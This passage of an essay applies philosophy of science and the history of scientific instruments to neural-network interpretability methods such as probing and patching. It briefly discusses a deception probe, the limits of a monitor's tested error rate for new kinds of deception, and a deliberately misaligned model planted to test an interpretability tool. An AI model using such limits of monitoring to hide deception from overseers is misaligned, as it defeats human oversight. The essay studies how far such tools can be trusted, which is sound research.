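*The Dead Salmons* draws on van Fraassen and on the pragmatist tradition in philosophy. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which is good if it helps people predict, manipulate and control the network. No single explanation is correct for every purpose. Instead, researchers choose which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error over those questions:

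L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are.

In the toy transformer from the beginning, both the first and the third entry at the gap show whether the subject is plural, but only the third affects the answer. Suppose that according to one explanation the network uses the first entry, and according to another it uses the third. If all the questions are about what the network outputs for ordinary sentences, both explanations have an error of zero. Now suppose that half the questions are about ordinary sentences, a quarter are about what happens when an experimenter reverses the first entry, and a quarter are about reversing the third. The first explanation is wrong about both interventions, so its error is 0.5, while the second's is still zero.

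This version of pragmatism therefore lets people choose the questions, but the best answer to each one is a fact about the network. *The Dead Salmons* also warns that usefulness on a task is not enough, because a method can look useful by chance or succeed just as well on a random network.

Williams and colleagues defend a similar pluralism. They criticize the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and recommend judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. In biology, researchers can study an organism as a system of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several, may be a problem only if we expect a single correct level of detail.

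This is a good response to disagreements between levels, but it doesn't cover disagreements within one level. Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders had the same purpose and level of detail, yet most of their features didn't match. Many of those features probably depend on how training happened to go.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a position between these two. Dennett asked whether beliefs are real, given that neuroscientists may never find a separate object in the brain for each one. He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even if the description has some exceptions.

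For example, listing 100 binary digits takes 100 bits. If the digits alternate between 0 and 1 with three exceptions, a shorter description gives the rule and the positions of the exceptions, at about 7 bits each. The pattern is real although the data do not follow it perfectly. Two people might also describe the same data with different patterns, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which was right.

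Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* applies Dennett's discussion to the concepts that researchers find with probes. A strong realist would say that each concept corresponds to something specific in the network. Someone who agreed with Dennett would say that concepts are real enough if they help predict and control what the network does. Others might say that only their usefulness matters, or that a better theory will replace them.

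Goedecke also gives an example of a pattern that depends on the observer's knowledge, in which a mind-reader who knows German examines the brain of someone who doesn't. By piecing together responses to particular letters, the mind-reader might find a combination of brain activity that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb, even though the person has no idea what a German verb is. A sufficiently powerful probe can similarly find concepts that a network doesn't have, so Goedecke advises against trusting a pattern until researchers have strengthened or weakened it and seen what happens.

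Dennett's standard therefore depends on which data the pattern is supposed to describe. Patterns in activations are easy to find, since probes can identify parts of speech even from a randomized layer of ELMo. There is a real pattern linking activations to grammar in that layer, although the layer has learned nothing. Patterns in how a network responds to interventions are harder to find and more informative. For Othello-GPT, a short description of the board and the rules predicts most of the network's behavior, even after researchers edit the board. That makes the board a good candidate for a real pattern, though the network seems to use other rules too late in the game.

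This reading seems to fit many current results best, since it allows explanations to be approximate without making them arbitrary. But a realist can fairly object that it doesn't explain why a short description works.

### Success on new inputs

Van Fraassen's comparison with mice explains why the methods in use today have good records, but not why a particular method continues to succeed. Suppose that 100 worthless probes each have a 5% chance of passing a benchmark. About five will pass, and selection fully explains their success. On a second, independent benchmark, each of the five still has a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 77% chance that all five fail. If a probe keeps passing new tests, selection is no longer a good explanation for its success.

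Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe worked on cases much more realistic than its training examples. A realist can say that the model represents something common to both kinds of case, and that the probe detects it. An instrumentalist can say that the cases are similar in some way that affects the probe's output, but to specify the similarity, they would have to make a claim about what happens inside the model. Van Fraassen would probably deny that every success needs such an explanation. That position is consistent, but it gives no basis for predicting where the probe will stop working.

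An instrumentalist can still justify trusting a tool on cases like those already tested. If a monitor makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its error rate on such cases is very likely below 1%, whatever its direction represents. The calculation doesn't apply to a new model or a new kind of deception, because the 300 cases weren't drawn from those.

Knowing a network's mechanism can help predict its behavior on untested inputs. Someone who knows that a network adds numbers with the pizza algorithm can predict that it will be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Geiger and colleagues say that an explanation is more likely to carry over to new inputs if its variables correspond to parts native to how the network works. They add that researchers often also want to know how a model will behave after more training, so it is important to understand how the network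 learns.

Realism doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold for new inputs. The explanation could be true of the tested cases while the network handles others by a different mechanism, as Othello-GPT may do late in the game. Researchers would have to check that the same mechanism is active on the new inputs. An instrumentalist can make the same check without deciding whether the mechanism's features are real. For both sides, causal evidence about the network justifies trusting an explanation beyond the tested cases.

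### If the theory of features changes

These positions imply different predictions about what would happen if researchers replaced their theory of features. The predictions extend the philosophers' views, since none of them was writing about this case.

A realist should expect later methods to find roughly the same features again and to explain why the earlier methods worked. This happened with Othello-GPT, where the "mine" and "yours" labels also explained why non-linear probes had succeeded with "black" and "white". The poor match between sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points is evidence against realism about the individual entries in their dictionaries, but not against realism about features in general.

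An entity realist should expect the parts that researchers can reliably manipulate to survive, though descriptions of them, such as "name mover", may change. But if a direction that researchers had used for years turned out to work only through a dormant pathway, an entity realist would have to stop treating the feature as real and keep only the measurement.

A constructive empiricist expects a new theory to account for all the old measurements, but has no reason to expect it to resemble the old theory. The position is therefore easy to maintain when theories change, including in the cases opponents of realism cite, where successful theories later proved false. Its disadvantage is that it gives no basis for predicting which parts of an explanation will last.

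In the framework of *The Dead Salmons*, a new theory of features changes which explanations researchers allow. They can then compare the error left by the best explanation of each kind. The paper suggests approaching the dispute over the linear representation hypothesis by measuring how well the best linear explanation does. If a new theory allowed a more accurate explanation, the old one would remain the best of its kind, and researchers could keep using it where the extra accuracy didn't matter.

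In Dennett's view, the old and new patterns could both be real. Gurnee and Tegmark's direction for release years still predicts the year, and Modell's curve describes more of the structure in the same activations. A strong realist would have to call the claim of a single time direction partly wrong, while someone who follows Dennett could call it a simpler description with more exceptions.

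## Experimental techniques that outlived their theories

Scientists have kept using some instruments after giving up the theories behind them. These instruments are a better guide to what might happen to probing and patching if the theory of features changes again than the many successful theories that turned out to be false, which give opponents of realism much of their evidence.

### Laudan's list

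The best-known argument from past failures is in Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan argues that a theory can't be close to the truth if the main things it describes don't exist. Yet many theories that made good predictions described things nobody now believes in. His examples include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly released), caloric (a fluid that many scientists identified with heat) and the ether (the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled). He guesses that for every highly successful past theory whose entities we still accept, there were half a dozen whose entities we don't.

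Theories about real things can also fail for a long time. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents had little success for about thirty years, until geologists adopted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. Laudan concludes that realists can't explain a theory's success just by pointing out that the things it describes exist.

Philosophers often read Laudan's argument as a pessimistic induction, which holds that most successful theories of the past were false, so today's probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that the source of the six-to-one ratio is unknown and that the list is not a random sample. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accept 72% of them and have abandoned 15%. But a pessimist doubts that current acceptance is a sign of truth, so this sample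 doesn't answer the argument either.

### Fresnel's equations after the ether

Some realists reply that only parts of the old theories were false. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos separate the assumptions that produced a theory's successes from those the successes didn't depend on. Psillos argues, for example, that the successful predictions of caloric theory didn't require heat to be a material substance. Kyle Stanford objects that realists use present-day theories to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the successes, so the two are bound to match. Psillos answers that we can identify the parts that produced the successes independently, by checking which assumptions a prediction used.

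In 1989 John Worrall proposed that what survives is mathematical structure, a position known as structural realism. His main example, which Henri Poincaré had used in 1900, is Augustin Fresnel's work on reflected light from the 1820s. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane in which it travels and reflects, Fresnel's equation is

r = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

Here i is the angle at which light reaches a surface, t is the angle at which it continues inside, and r is the height of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45°, t is about 28° and r is about −0.30, so the glass reflects r², or 9%, of the light. Fresnel thought the equation described vibrations in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory gives the same equation for electric fields, and physicists still use it although they no longer believe in the ether. In Worrall's view,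 Fresnel was right about how the quantities are related, though wrong about what they are.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a serious difficulty for views of this kind while discussing Bertrand Russell's philosophy. If a theory claims only that there are things related in a certain way, and its predictions about observable things are correct, the claim is almost guaranteed to be true as long as there are enough things. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms has a similar implication. A structural claim about a network is therefore informative only if it specifies which activations are related in that way and how to measure them.

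### Microscopes before and after 1873

Ian Hacking argued that experiments can develop independently of theory. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he points out that people go on believing what they see in a microscope even after the theory of how it works has changed completely.

For two centuries, users assumed that a microscope worked like a magnifying glass, with lenses bending light from each point of the specimen to a matching point in the image. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, who worked for the Zeiss company, showed that fine detail depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through small structures. If light from directly behind hits a set of lines a distance d apart, the first diffracted ray leaves at an angle θ given by

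sin θ = λ / d

where λ is the wavelength. The lens has to collect this ray as well as the light that goes straight through, or the lines will not appear. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, and lines 1 micrometre apart, θ is 33°. For lines 0.5 micrometres apart, sin θ would have to be 1.1, which is impossible, so no magnification can make them visible. Filling the space between specimen and lens with oil shortens the wavelength to about 0.37 micrometres. The ray then leaves at 47°, and a wide enough lens can collect it.

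Some microscopists concluded that looking through a microscope was not really seeing, but biologists kept their observations. Users' confidence in the instrument had never depended much on the old optical theory. As late as 1910, the best English microscopes, which craftsmen had developed mainly by trial and error, performed at least as well as Zeiss's.

Confidence in the microscope had to be earned. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to have one in his laboratory, and Hacking thinks he was right, because the lenses of the time produced so many distortions. Scientists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether certain globules were part of living tissue, and the globules turned out to be artifacts of the instrument.

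Hacking saw small dots in blood platelets under an electron microscope, and he uses them to show how microscopists settle such questions. His teacher, Richard Skaer, expected the dots to be artifacts. To check, they put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. The two instruments rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

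The grid provides a different kind of check. Manufacturers draw it at a large scale, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result, so users know what a good microscope should show.

### Measuring heat

In the winter of 1782–83, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured heat by putting a warm object in a chamber surrounded by ice and weighing the water that drained out. A second, outer layer of ice kept the room's warmth from melting the first. They found that melting a pound of ice takes as much heat as warming a pound of water by 75 °C, close to the modern figure of 80 °C. They described two theories of heat, as a fluid and as the motion of tiny particles, but didn't choose between them because their measurements didn't depend on the answer.

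Physicists abandoned the theory that heat is a fluid, caloric, around the middle of the nineteenth century, but Robert Bunsen still built a more accurate ice calorimeter in 1870. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood had found that some of the meltwater in the earlier design stayed trapped in the crushed ice and froze again. This would have spoiled the measurement whether or not heat was a fluid. Bunsen's version avoided the problem by measuring how much the ice shrank as it melted.

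Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* describes a harder problem with thermometers. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that already works. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water and expected a good thermometer to read halfway between the two temperatures. Mercury came closest of the liquids he tried, but the test works only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming.

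In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers with few assumptions, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees, while air thermometers agreed well. This was enough to reject mercury as a standard at those temperatures, though it did not prove that the air thermometers were right. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature scale using Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which treated heat as a fluid that is never destroyed. He redefined the scale in the 1850s after rejecting that assumption, but existing thermometers remained usable.

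### One stain and two theories

In 1873 Camillo Golgi discovered that soaking nerve tissue in potassium dichromate and then silver nitrate turned a few cells completely black and left the rest transparent. The stain was useful because it coloured so few cells that researchers could follow the branches of a single one. From his slides, Golgi concluded that nerve fibres join into a continuous network.

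Santiago Ramón y Cajal learned Golgi's staining method in 1887. He improved it by staining tissue twice and by using young animals, whose nerve fibres have less of the fatty coating that keeps the stain out. In 1888 he concluded that nerve cells are separate. He and Golgi shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to argue against Cajal's theory.

The stain could not settle the dispute by itself, because the gap at a typical junction between two nerve cells is about 20 nanometres wide and a light microscope can't separate points much closer than 200 nanometres. Other methods gave Cajal some support. August Forel, for example, observed that when a nerve cell dies after an injury, the damage tends to stop where that cell ends, which would be surprising in a continuous network. Electron microscopes showed the gaps in the 1950s. Anatomists still use Golgi's stain to study the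 shapes of nerve cells.

### Mesosomes

In the 1950s and 1960s, microbiologists using electron microscopes reported bag-shaped folds of membrane inside bacteria and named them mesosomes. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the retraction of this discovery to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers had usually preserved the bacteria with chemicals before slicing them, and this preparation produced the folds. Bacteria frozen very quickly instead generally lacked them. Microbiologists kept using the electron microscope but changed how they prepared specimens.

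The mesosome episode tests Hacking's argument from agreement, and philosophers dispute the result. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, describes Nicolas Rasmussen's view that agreement failed as a criterion, because for 15 years researchers treated images from several preparation techniques as evidence that mesosomes were real. Culp replies that the larger body of consistent results eventually indicated that mesosomes were not real, and that researchers used this agreement to reject them. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, disagrees and thinks that researchers relied instead on judgments about which procedures were reliable.

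What counts as a separate method matters because two procedures can share a source of error. Suppose that each of two procedures has a 5% chance of producing a certain artifact. If their errors are independent, the chance that both produce it is 0.25%. If a chemical used in both causes the artifact, the chance is still 5%, and the second procedure adds no evidence. Hudson is therefore right that someone has to judge the procedures themselves, which makes agreement harder to interpret, but agreement still has some value as evidence.

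### Phrenology

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the brain consists of 27 organs, each responsible for a trait or ability, and that a large organ pushes out the skull above it. His followers felt and measured people's heads to judge their character. They tended to collect cases that fit the theory and could explain away the others by saying that a different organ had compensated.

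Pierre Flourens tested Franz Joseph Gall's theory of phrenology in the 1820s by removing parts of animals' brains. Gall had assigned sexual desire to the cerebellum, at the back of the head, but animals without a cerebellum mainly had trouble coordinating their movements. In 2018 Oiwi Parker Jones and colleagues used brain scans of several thousand people to test whether the local shape of the head was related to the traits phrenologists had linked to it, and found no meaningful relationship.

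Phrenologists could measure a skull accurately whether or not their theory of the brain was true, but only that theory connected the measurements to a person's character. Once the theory was abandoned, the technique had no use. Gall's more general idea, that different parts of the brain do different things, outlived his method.

### What the lasting techniques had in common

The techniques that lasted met three conditions that phrenology did not. Users could calibrate them on known cases, independent methods agreed with them, and people could state and use their results without the original theory.

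| | Known case | Independent method | Result without the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscope | a manufactured grid | fluorescence and electron microscopes agree on the dots | there is a dot at this place in the cell |
| Ice calorimeter | a known weight of warm water | mixing hot and cold substances | this object melted so much ice |
| Golgi's stain | cells whose outlines other stains also show | injury studies and, later, electron microscopes | this cell has these branches |
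| Mesosome pictures | none | rapid freezing disagreed | cells prepared this way contain folds |
| Phrenology | mostly cases chosen to fit | brain surgery on animals disagreed | this skull is so many centimetres wide |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives similar conditions for trusting a result. A physicist can check a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength, by measuring the well-known spectrum of hydrogen. Another check is whether it detects a known contaminant, such as the oil a sample is dissolved in. According to the entry, no combination of such checks guarantees a correct result.

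It also quotes Robert Ackermann's explanation of why instruments survive. An instrument that reads 2 when exposed to some phenomenon will still read 2 after the theory changes, although scientists may decide that the reading means something else or, as with phrenology, that it no longer matters.

Like the theories on Laudan's list, these historical cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, so they can show why a technique might last but not how often techniques last.

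### Probing and patching by the same conditions

Interpretability researchers have compared their field with neuroscience and psychology. Sharkey says that causal interventions in interpretability follow the same principle as burning or cooling parts of a brain, or stimulating them with light. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a comparison with psychology's replication crisis, in which psychologists found that many published results did not hold up and adopted reforms such as registering their plans before collecting data. Hacking, Chang and the philosophers who wrote about mesosomes were not discussing neural networks, so applying their cases to probing and patching goes beyond their arguments.

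Calibration is easier for these methods than for most instruments. A method can be tested on networks compiled from known programs with Tracr, where it should find something, and on networks with random weights, where it should find nothing that training produced. *The Dead Salmons* adds other controls that are easy to build: randomizing one block of layers, rotating a representation at random, or using a copy of the network from partway through training. Each tests something different. A random rotation, for instance, preserves everything a linear probe could read but scrambles what each neuron responds to, so it could test whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions, as Cammarata believes.

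Physicists also had to adjust their standards of evidence to how much they searched. In the 1960s, particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs and informally accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which chance produces at a given point 0.27% of the time. They moved to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, after someone pointed out how many graphs the field was plotting each year. If an interpretability researcher made 1,000 independent comparisons across layers and positions, chance would produce about 2.7 results that met the three-standard-deviation threshold and 0.06 that met the four-standard-deviation threshold.

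**Independent agreement** is much harder to get. A linear probe and a steering vector built from the same labeled sentences may agree because both have picked up the same accidental correlation, just as two ways of preparing a specimen can produce the same artifact because they share a chemical. Even noising and denoising do not check each other the way two microscopes do, because they measure different effects.

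Stronger checks use a different kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their account of GPT-2 small's name circuit with ordinary text instead of patches. By contrast, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP resembles a mesosome, because the procedure that revealed the effect also helped to create it. Patching this direction does lower the logit difference, and chemically prepared bacteria do contain folds, but neither result shows what happens in an unpatched model or in untreated bacteria.

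Probing and causal intervention both produce results that can be used without a theory of features, though some results depend on theory more than others. A probe's accuracy on new sentences and the effect of replacing a head's output are usable whatever one thinks a feature is, just as the weight of ice melted in a calorimeter is usable whatever one thinks heat is. The score from distributed alignment search depends on which maps the researcher allowed. The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depend most on theory, since the main reason to expect them to mean anything is the theory that activations are sums of a few feature directions.

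Golgi's stain showed the shapes of nerve cells well but couldn't show whether the cells touched, and that question stayed open for decades. A good method for interpreting neural networks could leave a claim about representation undecided for as long. For example, a linear probe can show that a model's activations predict the day of the week without showing whether the model stores the days as seven separate features or one circle. More slides or more probes of the same kind would not settle either question.

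### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a device people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors was disabled in turn to see whether three video games would still run. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 affected only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game. In fact, each transistor performs a small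 step in operations such as adding or storing numbers, which the games use differently.

Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although representing brightness was not their function. Other analyses detected real features of the chip, such as its clock signal, but didn't reveal how it processes information. The study effectively tested the methods on a system that was already understood, and they performed badly.

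They were writing about neuroscience, but their results are an obvious warning for interpretability. The brightness result is like a probe that reads information the network doesn't use for that purpose. The "Donkey Kong transistors" are like an attention head named after the only task researchers tested it on.

Patching could do better than disabling transistors if the researcher already had a good hypothesis. For example, one part of a processor adds binary digits. It takes two digits and a carry from the previous column, and produces a digit and a new carry. If the inputs are 1, 0 and a carry of 1, the total is 2, which is 10 in binary, so it produces 0 and carries 1. Replacing the first digit with a 0 from another run should make it produce 1 and carry 0. A researcher who suspected that this part adds could test all eight combinations of inputs. A researcher who had the same access to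 the chip, but didn't know which values to swap or what to expect, might copy the part's state between Donkey Kong and Pitfall and would probably just see a game crash.

### Limits of the comparison

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than cells or brains. Researchers can record every activation without disturbing it, whereas the chemicals used to prepare a biological specimen can alter it. They can also rerun the same input with a single number changed, or build a network with the same architecture and random weights. Golgi could not have compared a brain with an identical one whose cells had learned nothing. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse for leaving out controls, and may be able to detect artifacts in weeks where microbiologists took decades.

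Interpretability researchers rarely have independent access to the features they claim to find. Microscopists could study the dots in platelets with biochemistry and with microscopes that rely on different physics. The evidence for a "deception" feature comes almost entirely from one network's weights, activations and outputs, together with human-written labels. Analyzing the same activations in a second way does not provide the kind of independent check that Hacking attributes to a second type of microscope.

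Neural networks also change faster than the organisms biologists study. A stain that works on one brain usually works on the next, but researchers generally have to train a new probe for each network, and a circuit in GPT-2 small may have no counterpart in a current model. Probing could last as a technique while researchers lose interest in most of the directions it has found, along with the models that contained them.

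The nearest equivalent of Hacking's metal grid is a network in which researchers have planted a property, so they know it is there. One example is the misaligned model that Anthropic used to test its tool for translating activations into text. However, a planted property may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, as the neatly separated variables in Tracr's networks are. A method that passes such a test may therefore still fail on an ordinarily trained network.
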